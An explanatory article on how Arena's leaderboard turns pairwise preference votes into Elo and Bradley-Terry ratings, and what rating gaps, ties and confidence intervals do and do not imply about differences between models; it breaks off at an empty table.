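# What rating gaps from pairwise preference votes imply about capability and safety differences between AI models

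## How do votes on pairs of answers become a rating?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are hard to compare because much of what people ask of them, such as writing a cover letter, has no answer key and can't be marked reliably by a computer. Preference leaderboards use human votes instead. A visitor to the site sees two answers to the same prompt, without the names of the models that wrote them, and votes for the better one. A statistical method then turns all the votes into one number per model, its rating. The rating gap is the difference between two models' ratings on the same leaderboard on the same date.

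The best-known of these leaderboards is Arena, a public site that has also gone by the names Chatbot Arena and LMArena. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on 9,241,799 votes. The first ten stood within 26 points of each other. (The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.)

| Rank | Model | Developer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
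| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1,527 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1,520 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1,512 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1,512 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,507 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,504 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1,503 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502 |
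| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1,501 |

### From prompt to vote

One comparison on Arena is called a battle. A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. A vote for one of the two answers is called a decisive vote. Visitors who cannot choose may press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with the same pair until they have a favourite (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). After the vote, the site reveals the models' names. It then draws new models for the next response, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026).

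Voters compare two answers instead of giving each a mark out of ten because, as Chiang and colleagues point out, it is difficult to hold many strangers to one grading standard. Two voters may disagree about what deserves a seven and still agree about which of two answers they prefer.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names are revealed count, and votes from a separate mode in which users pick the two models themselves are excluded. Some users try to identify a model by asking its name. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter for such conversations, which caught just under 4% of votes in July 2025.

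Arena chooses which two models each visitor compares. Under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), publicly available models usually have equal chances of appearing, but Arena may show new or leading ones more often. Developers can also enter unreleased models under code names. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically gets more, before it goes on the leaderboard.

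Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from battles that begin as ordinary one-model chats. It turns 10% of these chats into battles partway through. The user can skip the vote, and Arena then discards the battle.

### Who runs the site

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, within LMSYS, a collective that also built language models. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) reported the first results after about a week of voting, with 4,700 votes covering nine models. LMSYS's own Vicuna-13B came first. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes. In September 2024 the project moved to its own site to give it more independence, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024).

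Arena is now a company, founded in 2025 according to *Arena*, a profile by its investor Lightspeed. The profile names Anastasios Angelopoulos as chief executive, Wei-Lin Chiang as chief technology officer and Ion Stoica as chairman. All three co-wrote the 2024 paper. The company took its present name in January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users. By June it reported more than 10 million, and 82 million votes across the whole platform, which also ranks image, video and coding models (Arena, 2026). In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers, so some of its customers are companies whose models it ranks.

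### The Elo update

The first leaderboard used a method from chess. Arpad Elo, a physicist and strong player, devised it for the United States Chess Federation around 1960, and the international federation took it up in 1970. Every player carries a rating, which moves after each game:

R′ = R + K(S − E)

Here R is the old rating and R′ the new one. S is the score in the game: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, one half for a draw. E is the score the ratings predicted, and it depends only on how far ahead the player was beforehand:

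E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

When two players have equal ratings, E is 0.5. A player 400 points ahead has an E of 10/11, or about 0.91, which is odds of ten to one. A favourite therefore gains few points by winning and loses many by losing, and K scales both changes.

Zheng and colleagues wanted a system that could handle many models when most pairs had few votes, place a new model after a small number of comparisons, and rank all the models in a single order. Elo seemed likely to meet all three requirements, and they found that its ratings predicted the win rates in their early data "relatively well".

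Unfortunately, the ratings depend on the order of the battles. Suppose two models, A and B, both start at 1,000, with K at 32. A wins the first battle, and the ratings become 1,016 and 984. A is now a slight favourite, with an E of 0.546, so when B wins the second battle, A drops by 17.5 points, more than it gained. A finishes on 998.5 and B on 1,001.5. If the same two battles happen in the opposite order, A finishes ahead. Each model has one win in both cases, but the model that won last leads. Longer streaks widen the gap. If A wins ten battles and then loses ten, it finishes about 130 points behind B despite their even record.

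Giving extra weight to recent games is mostly useful in chess, because players improve and decline, and last month's games are better evidence of their current skill than games from ten years ago. A language model does not improve or decline once its developer has finished training it, so giving extra weight to recent battles only adds noise. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a tutorial, describes a demonstration with Arena's data in which processing the battles in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially.

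Lowering Elo's K-factor makes ratings swing less, but a strong new model then takes longer to climb. After trying to solve this by tuning, LMSYS settled on shuffling the battles into 1,000 random orders and calculating the scores from all of them. This made the ratings more stable, but their uncertainty ranges were too wide because they included the instability of the Elo procedure itself.

### The Bradley-Terry fit

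In December 2023, Arena stopped updating ratings game by game, as chess federations do. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* post announcing the change gave two reasons why votes need not be processed in sequence. Arena holds the complete record of every battle in one place, whereas chess federations need a rule that players around the world can apply one game at a time. Most of the models also do not change.

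The replacement is older than Elo. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929 as a way to rank chess players from incomplete tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952, for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time, and it bears their names. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor one fixed strength and makes the odds of winning depend only on the difference between two strengths. On Arena's scale:

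P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

This is the same curve as Elo's expected score. What differs is how the ratings come out of the data. Arena uses maximum likelihood: for any candidate set of ratings, the formula gives a probability for each recorded result, and the product of those probabilities measures how well the ratings account for the whole record. The computer looks for the set with the largest product. Shuffling the battles cannot change a product, so order drops out. (A tie counts as half a win for each side.)

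To illustrate the fit, suppose voters compare three models, with 100 votes per pair. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C 70 times.

Taken alone, a 60–40 record corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, and a 70–30 record to about 147. If A beats B 60–40 and B beats C 60–40, those two gaps put A about 141 points above C, but a 70–30 record for A against C implies 147. No three ratings reproduce all three records exactly, so the fitted ratings can only approximate them.

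The ratings fit best when the number of wins the formula predicts for each model equals the number it actually had. A won 130 battles in all, B won 100 and C won 70. A's record against B matches B's record against C, so the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. Call this gap g. A's predicted win rates against B, at a gap of g, and against C, at a gap of 2g, must add up to 1.30, which makes g about 72 points.

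| Pair | Wins in 100 battles | Gap from that pair alone | Fitted gap | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 70 | 72 | 60.3 |
| B against C | 60 | 70 | 72 | 60.3 |
| A against C | 70 | 147 | 145 | 69.7 |

The predictions are off by less than half a win in each row, so the formula describes these votes well. It would also have worked without any battles between A and C. Based on their battles with B, the fit would have put A and C 141 points apart and predicted that A beats C 69.2% of the time.

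Arena relies heavily on this kind of inference. Its 427 models make 90,951 possible pairs, so even an equal split of the votes would give each pair only about a hundred battles, and the actual split is far from equal. Models that left the site in 2023 never faced the models of 2026, so Arena estimates the rating gap between them entirely from chains of shared opponents.

An unequal split also gives the pairs with the most battles more influence over the ratings when no set of ratings matches every pair's record exactly. If A and C had met 10,000 times, their fitted gap would have been almost exactly 147. To estimate the ratings that an even draw would have given, Chiang and colleagues weight each battle by the inverse of the chance that the site would show that pair. Arena revised the weights in July 2025, and LMArena later published the code that computes the leaderboard.

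People kept using the name "Elo" after the switch to Bradley-Terry. The post that announced the switch listed its new results under "Arena Elo Rating" and described Bradley-Terry as the maximum-likelihood version of the underlying Elo model, which is reasonable because the two share the same curve. In January 2026, LMArena's *FAQ* still said that votes updated scores through "the Elo rating system", two years after this had stopped being true. The current version names Bradley-Terry and calls it similar to Elo. An "Arena Elo" in a news story or launch announcement from 2024 or later is almost certainly a Bradley-Terry rating.

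### Only differences count

In the three-model example, the fit determined only the gaps between ratings. Ratings of 145, 72 and 0 fit the votes as well as 1,145, 1,072 and 1,000, because adding the same number to every rating doesn't change the gaps or the predicted win rates. To get definite numbers, someone has to fix one point on the scale, and Chiang and colleagues do this by setting one model's strength to zero.

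The last step converts the strengths into the familiar four-digit ratings. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil write in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings, a change they call "purely cosmetic". (The multiplier is 400 for strengths in base-10 logarithms and about 174 for natural logarithms, which the 2024 paper uses.) A rating of 1,500 therefore does not mean that a model is 50% better than one rated 1,000.

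This also means that ratings from different leaderboards cannot be subtracted from one another. Arena fits a separate ranking for each kind of prompt, so the ratings have no common zero. On the same day, Arena (2026) rated Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 overall and 1,549 on software and IT prompts, but this does not mean the model is 22 points better at software than at other things. Readers can instead compare its lead over the same rival on each list. Its lead over the second-place model was 7 points overall and 1 point on software.

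Comparing ratings from different dates raises the same problem. Vicuna-13B topped the first leaderboard in May 2023 with a rating of 1,169, which measured it against eight other models but not against any released since. In November 2026, a model listed as Vicuna 13B ranked 393rd. The order of the nine original names has changed far less than their ratings. Only Alpaca and OpenAssistant have swapped places.

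### What the fit takes for granted

The Bradley-Terry formula assigns each model a single strength, whatever the prompt or opponent. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and C beats A in 60 of 100. This could happen if each model were weak where the one that beats it is strong. All three have 100 wins, so the fit gives them equal ratings and predicts an even split for every pair, although each actual split was 60-40. A model that is excellent at code but dull at fiction likewise gets one rating somewhere in between. Chiang and colleagues note that even when the formula is false, the estimates still converge as votes accumulate, and valid margins of error are still available. A rating can therefore be precise as an average and still be a poor guide to a particular pairing.

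A model's strength also has to stay constant over time. When LMSYS adopted the new method, it began rating dated versions of the same product separately, because a developer can change a model on its own servers without telling anyone.

The formula also assumes that only the two models' strengths influence a vote. In battles that begin as ordinary chats, Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage when the earlier part of the conversation came from the same company. Arena added a term for each effect to the fit. This is a reasonable correction, but it only covers biases that someone has thought to look for.

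Multiplying the probabilities of all the results together assumes that the votes are independent. Real votes are not fully independent, because one person may vote hundreds of times and many people paste in the same popular prompt. Arena limits how many battles it keeps for its most frequent prompts, a rule that removed about 10% of all votes when it tightened its filters in July 2025. Since September 2025, it has also excluded voters whose choices look statistically arbitrary.

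A rating reflects the prompts and voters that produced it, and the fit pools votes from different months as if both had stayed the same. But the votes that Arena began counting in May 2026 come from longer, harder prompts, and more of them involve coding.

LMSYS ran into this difficulty as soon as it rated the versions of GPT-4 separately. The March 2023 version was rated 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a surprising result for an update. People might have preferred the older model. But it had been off the site since the summer, so it had faced different opponents, and the voters or their prompts might have changed since then. The ratings could not distinguish between these explanations. LMSYS put the old version back into battles, some directly against its successor, and after 1,000 new votes it was still performing well.

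## What does a rating gap say about which model wins?

The Bradley-Terry formula turns any rating gap into a win probability, which is the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model's answer on a prompt drawn from the leaderboard's usual mix.

| Rating gap | Win probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 1.06 to 1 |
| 25 | 53.6% | 1.15 to 1 |
| 45 | 56.4% | 1.30 to 1 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.78 to 1 |
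| 200 | 76.0% | 3.16 to 1 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |

On Arena's leaderboard of 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Claude Fable 5.2 by 25 points, which gives Carbon a 53.6% chance of beating it, not much better than a coin flip. Carbon's 7-point lead over second-placed Gemini 4 Argon gives it a 51.0% chance. The tenth-placed model, 26 points behind Carbon, would be expected to win about 46% of their matchups.

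When two models' ratings are nearly equal, a one-point change in the gap changes the win probability by about 0.14 percentage points. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly press table of Arena's results, listed Fable 5.2 one point higher for the same week, and in seventh place instead of eighth. The extra point lowers Carbon's probability of beating Fable 5.2 from 53.59% to 53.45%, so the change of rank has no practical importance.

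For gaps up to about 100 points, each rating point adds about 0.14 percentage points to the favourite's chance of winning, starting from 50%. Each point adds less as the gap widens further, because a probability cannot pass 100%. Widening the gap from 300 to 400 points adds only 6 percentage points, compared with 14 for the first 100 points.

Larger gaps appear further down the list, but the lower-rated model still wins more often than many readers would guess. Arena's page recommends DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rated 1,436, as a solid model at a hundredth of the leaders' price. It trails Carbon by 91 points and would be expected to win 37% of their matchups. Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, trails Carbon by 222 points and would be expected to win 22%.

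### What happens to undecided votes

These percentages only approximate the share of people who choose each answer, because many people choose neither. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.8 million Arena battles from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters pressed "tie" in 18.7% of them and "both are bad" in 17.0%, so about 36% of votes had no winner. The paper's own ratings count both kinds of vote as half a win for each model.

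With that convention, a "win probability" of 53.6% is really an expected score: the share of battles won plus half the share left undecided. Suppose 36 of 100 battles between Carbon and Fable 5.2 end without a decision. Carbon gets 18 points from those, and it needs 35.6 outright wins to reach 53.6. Fable 5.2 wins the remaining 28.4. The split changes with the number of undecided votes, although the rating gap is 25 points in every row:

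| Undecided, per 100 battles | Voters pick Carbon | Voters pick Fable 5.2 | Carbon's share of decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.6 | 46.4 | 53.6% |
| 25 | 41.1 | 33.9 | 54.8% |
| 36 | 35.6 | 28.4 | 55.6% |

The middle row may be closer to the present. Arena publishes a version of its text leaderboard without ties, and in a snapshot from shortly before Gemini 4 Neon joined, the leading models had about a quarter fewer votes in that version. Claude Fable 5, for example, had 45,469 votes with ties and 34,368 without. If this version also leaves out "both are bad" votes, which is unclear, the undecided share has fallen since 2024. One likely cause is the battles that begin as ordinary chats, since Arena counts only decisive votes from them.

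Leaving ties out also widens the gaps between ratings, because a tie counts as an even result and pulls two models' ratings together. Carbon led Claude Fable 5 by 22 points with ties counted and by 27 without them, though nobody had voted differently. Gaps from two leaderboards are therefore directly comparable only if both treat ties the same way.

Counting a tie as half a win is convenient, but it hides how often models tie. A model with 54 wins and 46 losses gets the same score as a model with 8 wins, no losses and 92 ties, although only the first was ever judged worse than its opponent. Statisticians have had formulas that predict ties separately since the 1960s, and Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues tried two of them on Arena's votes in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024).

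In the older of the two, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, the difference a voter perceives varies from battle to battle around the true gap. If it is smaller than some threshold h, the voter cannot tell the answers apart and calls a tie. On Arena's scale:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(gap − h)/400))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((gap + h)/400))

Ties make up the rest. If equally strong models tie in 36% of battles, h is about 131 points. Setting h to zero gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula.

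Davidson's version, from 1970, has no threshold. It gives ties a weight of their own, alongside the strengths a and b of the two models:

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

The number ν sets how common ties are. The formula for B's chance of winning has b in the numerator instead of a, so the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's is a to b, as in the Bradley-Terry model. A gap in Davidson's ratings therefore describes the odds only among votes that aren't ties.

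In both formulas, ties become rarer as the rating gap grows, but they decline more slowly in Davidson's. If equally rated models tie in 36% of battles, two models 400 points apart would tie in 13% under Rao and Kupper's formula and 24% under Davidson's.

Neither fits Arena's votes well. Ameli and colleagues found that using a single tie parameter for all pairs gave errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. When they instead let the parameter vary by pair, combining a contribution from each of the two models, the error on ties fell about a hundredfold and the predictions of wins and losses improved by a comparable amount. How often two models tie evidently depends heavily on which models they are, and the gap between their ratings is a poor predictor of it.

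Arena has not adopted a tie model of this kind, as far as its published code shows. At release, the package behind LMArena's leaderboards contained the Bradley-Terry model and an extension for contextual features such as style. The published gap combines ties with wins and losses, and a reader cannot separate them without the votes.

### How often, and by how much

Voters on Arena say which answer is better but can't say how much better, so a narrow preference and an overwhelming one both count as one win.

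Suppose every answer could be marked out of 100. On 80 of 100 prompts, model A gets 71 and model B gets 70. On the other 20, which are difficult, A gets 20 and B gets 90. B's average is 74 and A's is 60.8, so most people would rather have B. But if voters always notice the one-mark difference, A wins 80 of the 100 battles and leads by 241 rating points.

Real voters would often miss a difference of one mark. If they called a tie on all 80 of the ordinary prompts, B would score 60% and lead by 70 points. A takes the lead once voters pick its slightly better answer more than 62.5% of the time on those prompts. Which model leads therefore depends on how often voters notice small differences, even though the answers are the same.

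For the same reason, the gap between Carbon and Fable 5.2 could have several explanations. Carbon might be very slightly better on nearly everything. It might instead be clearly better on about 7% of prompts and indistinguishable on the rest, since winning all of the 7% and half of the others also gives 53.6%. Or each model might be much better than the other on a large set of prompts, with Carbon's set a little larger. Which explanation is right matters a lot to someone who uses a chatbot for only one kind of task.

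This way of counting understates rare, serious mistakes the most. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a hundred, those answers lose it at most one battle in a hundred, which is worth about 7 rating points near an even score. A slightly more pleasant tone in its other answers could easily make up for that.

### Do the gaps add up?

When each model has a single rating, model A's lead over model C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, regardless of how people vote between A and C directly.

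Ameli and colleagues set out the assumptions behind this. One, called strong stochastic transitivity, requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A's win rate against C is at least the higher of those two rates. A stricter one, linear stochastic transitivity, requires the win probability to be an increasing function of the difference between two scores. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter still, because it also specifies the shape of that function.

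Intransitive preferences, such as the earlier circle of three models that each beat the next, violate all of these. But additivity can also fail when everyone agrees on the order. Suppose A beats B in 60 battles of 100 and B beats C in 60 of 100, but A beats C in only 62. The order is clear and strong stochastic transitivity holds. The best-fitting ratings put 52 points between neighbours, and they miss every record:

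| Pair | Observed wins in 100 | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 57.4 |
| B against C | 60 | 57.4 |
| A against C | 62 | 64.6 |

A 60–40 record on its own corresponds to a gap of 70 points, so the published gap between A and B would be 18 points too small. That is a large error on a leaderboard where the top ten models are within 26 points of each other.

Easy prompts could plausibly produce this pattern. Suppose that on 40% of prompts any competent model gives a fine answer, so voters call a tie or pick at random. Then even a perfect model could not score more than 80% against a competent one, which corresponds to a gap of 241 points. But the formula has no upper limit, so small gaps between neighbouring models could add up to 400 points between two models, implying a higher win rate than the stronger one could ever reach in direct battles.

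To check a predicted head-to-head score, an analyst can fit the ratings, preferably without that pair's battles, and test whether the prediction misses the actual record by more than chance would explain. A single pair is rarely enough, because with about 100 battles, roughly Arena's average per pair, chance alone commonly shifts the result by 5 percentage points, twice the errors in the table above. Detecting errors that small takes thousands of battles between the same two models, or a pattern across many pairs, such as heavy favourites regularly winning less often than predicted.

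Arena's first Elo ratings passed a loose version of this check, but they covered only nine models. Today's biggest gaps are much harder to check. On the version of the leaderboard without ties, Arena rated Gemini 4 Carbon 363 points above the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which implies Carbon would win 89% of the decisive votes between them. Visitors have almost certainly never compared the two, and small departures from additivity at each link in the chain of opponents between them could add up to a large one.

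Pairs near the top have a milder form of this problem. According to IT之家, Carbon had 4,262 votes and Fable 5.2 had 5,216 across all opponents. Few of those votes can have come from battles between the two, so the 25-point gap mostly reflects how each did against other models.

Ameli and colleagues relax the assumption with an idea that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. They treat each model's performance as something that varies around an average, and they allow two models' performances to rise and fall together. The win probability then depends on the difference in averages divided by a spread that is specific to the pair:

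z = (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_AB), where s_AB = var(A) + var(B) − 2 cov(A, B)

Here μ is a model's average performance, and z replaces the gap in the formula. If two models do well and badly on the same prompts, as two versions of one product might, their covariance is high and the spread is small, so a model with even a small lead wins most battles. If they have different strengths, the variation between prompts often outweighs the same lead.

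For example, suppose two models' average ratings differ by 25 points. If the spread √(s_AB) is half the usual size, the difference acts like 50 points and the stronger model scores 57.1%. If the spread is twice the usual size, the difference acts like 12.5 points and the stronger model scores 51.8%. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model assigns 53.6% in both cases. The richer statistical model needs many more parameters because, without further constraints, it has one covariance for every pair of models. For a leaderboard of 427 models, one rating per model is much easier to estimate and read.

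### Ratings and rising standards

Because the ratings have no fixed zero, the same model can have very different numbers in two fits. In an example that LMArena distributes with its ranking package, fitted to votes it released in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro is rated 1,124 and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,061. On the late-2026 board without ties, they are rated 1,445 and 1,395, each more than 300 points higher, although neither model has improved. The gap between them differs much less, at 63 points in the first fit and 50 in the second, even though the two fits use different votes and settings.

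If the votes reflect a stable level of quality, a model should always do equally well against the same opponents. Chen and colleagues tested this with models that do not change, which were dated versions, such as the March 2023 GPT-4, and models whose parameters are public and fixed. They took 1,260,967 votes on pairs of such models and compared each pair only with itself over time.

Voters became steadily harsher. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

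The obvious alternative explanation is that people started asking harder questions. Controlling for language, coding, mathematics and seven markers of difficulty barely changed the trend, and it was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. The public record contains no prompt text, though, so a shift that these labels miss remains possible. A change in who votes does not explain the rise either. It was 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher on their very first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. (The researchers identify voters by network address, so some of these "voters" may be several people in one office.)

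The most natural explanation is that people got used to better AI, though Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether voters demanded more or became better at spotting flaws. A single impressive answer does not seem to cause the effect, because seeing a strong model in one battle did not make people harsher in the next.

Comparisons between the two answers were much steadier. Where the models' ratings differed by at least 20 points, the stronger model won about two thirds of the decisive votes, and the trend in that share in 2024 was 0.00 points a month. Over the 7.4 months of 2024 in the data, the 95% interval for its total change was −1.9 to +1.9 points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023. It dropped in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of models, and from December onward it stayed 4 to 6 points below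 its May 2023 level.

So a gap can be fairly stable while satisfaction with both models falls. Ratings can also climb without people rejecting fewer answers. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the average rating of the models in Arena's battles rose by 245 points, while the overall share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6%. Arena notes that the mean rating of its top five text models has risen from a little over 1,000 to nearly 1,500 since May 2023. That is good evidence that voters would prefer the new models to the old ones by a wide margin, but not that they are happier with the answers they get.

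Rising standards can even change the rating gaps if "both are bad" counts as half a win. Suppose the stronger of two models always wins two thirds of the decisive votes. When 64% of votes are decisive, its expected score is 60.7%, which corresponds to a gap of 75 rating points. If "both are bad" then rises by 14 percentage points at the expense of decisive votes, as it did in 2024, the score falls to 58.3% and the gap to 58 points. In ratings fitted to the later votes alone, the weaker model would appear to have gained on the stronger one, although people who chose an answer still chose the stronger model just as often. Computed from decisive votes only, the gap would be 120 points in both periods.

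Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in the battles as a reference. In their data, "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of 18 frequently judged models, with an average rise of 1.40 points a month across all 18. When they subtracted the monthly changes in other models' battles, the average fell to 0.19. They also propose asking each voter two separate questions: which answer is better, and whether each one is acceptable. Arena's four buttons combine these questions, so a voter who finds both answers bad but one less bad than the other can record only one of those opinions.

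## How large must a gap be before it is more than chance?

A model's rating depends on which prompts and voters happened to be in the sample. If Arena collected the same number of votes again from the same kinds of people, every rating would change slightly, and some neighbouring models would swap places. To show the size of these chance differences, Arena prints a 95% confidence interval beside each rating, such as 1,527 ± 10 for Gemini 4 Carbon, where 10 is the interval's half-width. The method is designed so that, if the sampling were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true rating, meaning the one that an unlimited number of similar votes would give.

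### The error in one rating

The half-width depends mainly on the number of votes, and a reader can estimate it by hand. Suppose a model fights n battles against opponents of about its own strength, whose ratings are already well measured. Each battle is then like a coin toss, and the share it wins has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 0.5/√n. Near an even score, one rating point changes the chance of winning by 0.00144, so dividing by that number converts the error into rating points:

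standard error ≈ (0.5/√n) / 0.00144 ≈ 347/√n

About 95% of chance deviations are smaller than 1.96 standard errors, which gives:

95% half-width ≈ 681/√n

Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many votes. The half-widths that IT之家 listed for 16 to 22 November 2026 are close to this formula for new models, and somewhat larger for models with many votes:

| Model | Votes | 681/√n | Published half-width |
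|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4,262 | 10.4 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5,555 | 9.1 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27,193 | 4.1 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64,074 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84,188 | 2.3 | 3 |

The close match for Carbon is partly luck. A tie between equal models adds no scatter, because it counts as the half-win that the ratings predict. If a quarter of votes are ties, the half-width shrinks to about 590/√n, or 9.0 for Carbon. But Carbon is stronger than most of its opponents, and lopsided battles give less information about a model's strength than even ones, which widens the interval.

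Once a model has very many votes, more votes barely narrow its interval. In a table that Arena published shortly before Neon joined, a Meta model with 156,876 votes had a half-width of 4, while the formula gives 1.7. This is probably because the interval also reflects uncertainty in the opponents' ratings and in the corrections that Arena builds into the fit, which extra votes for one model do little to reduce.

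### Two ways to compute an interval

Chiang and colleagues considered two methods. One, the bootstrap, imitates collecting votes again by drawing a new set of the same size at random from the existing votes, with some repeated and others left out. Each new set gives new ratings, and the spread of a model's ratings across many sets shows how much chance could move its rating.

The other method needs only one fit. A textbook standard error assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right and works out from it how much the votes should scatter. The "sandwich" formula measures how much they actually scatter:

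V = H⁻¹ S H⁻¹

V contains the variances of the ratings, which are their squared standard errors. In the formula for V, S sits between two copies of H⁻¹. H describes how quickly the fit gets worse as the ratings move away from their best values, and S is the observed scatter in how strongly individual votes pull on the ratings. Because S is based on observed scatter, the margins of error can stay valid even when the Bradley-Terry formula is false.

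Chiang and colleagues chose the sandwich estimator because it gave smaller intervals in large samples. The project's older public code used the bootstrap instead, until LMArena replaced it with a closed-form calculation in the package that now computes the leaderboard. LMArena did not name the formula in its announcement, but it is probably the sandwich estimator. In Arena's table, a model with only 819 votes had an interval half-width of 21. The ordinary formula gives 24 for that many votes, and the version that allows for ties gives 21.

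Chiang and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated votes between models with known strengths. The intervals contained the true strengths about as often as they should, however many models were included. But the simulated votes were independent and followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so the result is weak evidence of how the intervals perform when real votes break those assumptions.

### Testing a difference

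Two intervals can overlap even when the gap between the ratings is too large to be plausible as chance. In IT之家's table, Gemini 4 Neon has 1,513 ± 9 and Claude Opus 4.7 has 1,501 ± 4. Neon's interval therefore starts at 1,504 and Opus 4.7's ends at 1,505. To test the gap itself, a reader needs the half-width of the difference. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

√(9² + 4²) ≈ 9.8

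The gap is 12 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 22, which excludes zero. If the two models were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. Neon's rating is one point lower on Arena's own page, which makes the gap 11. The interval for that gap also excludes zero, but so narrowly that rounding in the published half-widths could change the result.

| Pair | Gap | Half-width of the difference | 95% interval for the gap |
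|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon and Argon | 7 | 11.2 | −4 to 18 |
| Argon and Muse Wonder | 9 | 7.8 | 1 to 17 |
| Neon and Opus 4.7 | 12 | 9.8 | 2 to 22 |
| Carbon and Fable 5.2 | 24 | 13.5 | 11 to 37 |

Carbon's first place over Argon could easily be chance. Its lead over Claude Fable 5.2 almost certainly isn't, but that lead isn't large, since the interval corresponds to a win probability between 51.5% and 55.4%.

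The simple formula treats the errors in the two ratings as independent, which is only approximately true. If a shared opponent's rating is too high, both models' ratings rise together, and that error cancels in the difference. Direct battles between the two models increase the error in the difference, because each vote pushes one rating up and the other down. Since most battles are against other opponents, the formula probably overstates the uncertainty slightly. An exact test needs the covariance of the two ratings, which Arena's table does not include.

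### Rank spread

Arena also turns the intervals into a range of ranks for each model, called the rank spread. In Arena's definition:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

Neon's interval in the November table runs from 1,504 to 1,522. No model has a lower limit above 1,522, so Neon's best rank is 1. All nine other models in the top ten have upper limits above 1,504, so its worst rank is 10. This range includes ranks that would put Neon below Opus 4.7, a possibility that the test of the difference rejected.

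Requiring two intervals to be separate is stricter than testing the gap, because it allows for Neon's true rating being at the bottom of its interval while Opus 4.7's is at the top of its own. Independent errors rarely combine that way. The two intervals separate only at a gap of 13 points, the sum of their half-widths, while a gap of 9.8 is enough to pass the test. For two models with equally wide intervals, the separation rule has a false alarm rate of about 0.6% instead of 5%. Separate intervals are therefore good evidence of a difference, but overlapping ones do not show that two models are equal.

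Arena goes further and calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. In the table before Neon joined, Carbon had a spread of 1 to 3 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 3 to 10, so they counted as tied, even though Carbon led by 19 points and their confidence intervals did not overlap. For comparing two particular models, it is better to test the gap between their ratings than to use the rank spreads.

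Rank spreads are very wide for new models in the crowded part of the list. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 24th in the same table, with 3,995 votes and a spread of 9 to 50. A Google model three places higher, with 132,181 votes, had a spread of 13 to 31. Arena used to publish only the best rank in the spread, under a rule that Chiang and colleagues designed to rarely understate a model's performance. That rule would have moved Kimi K3.1 Pro up to ninth because it had few votes. Arena now sorts models by rating and shows the spread beside the rank.

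### How many votes a gap needs

If two models have n votes each, the half-width of their difference is √2 × 681/√n, or about 963/√n. Setting this equal to the gap gives the number of votes each model needs:

n ≈ 2 × (681/gap)²

| Gap | Votes needed for each model |
|---|---|
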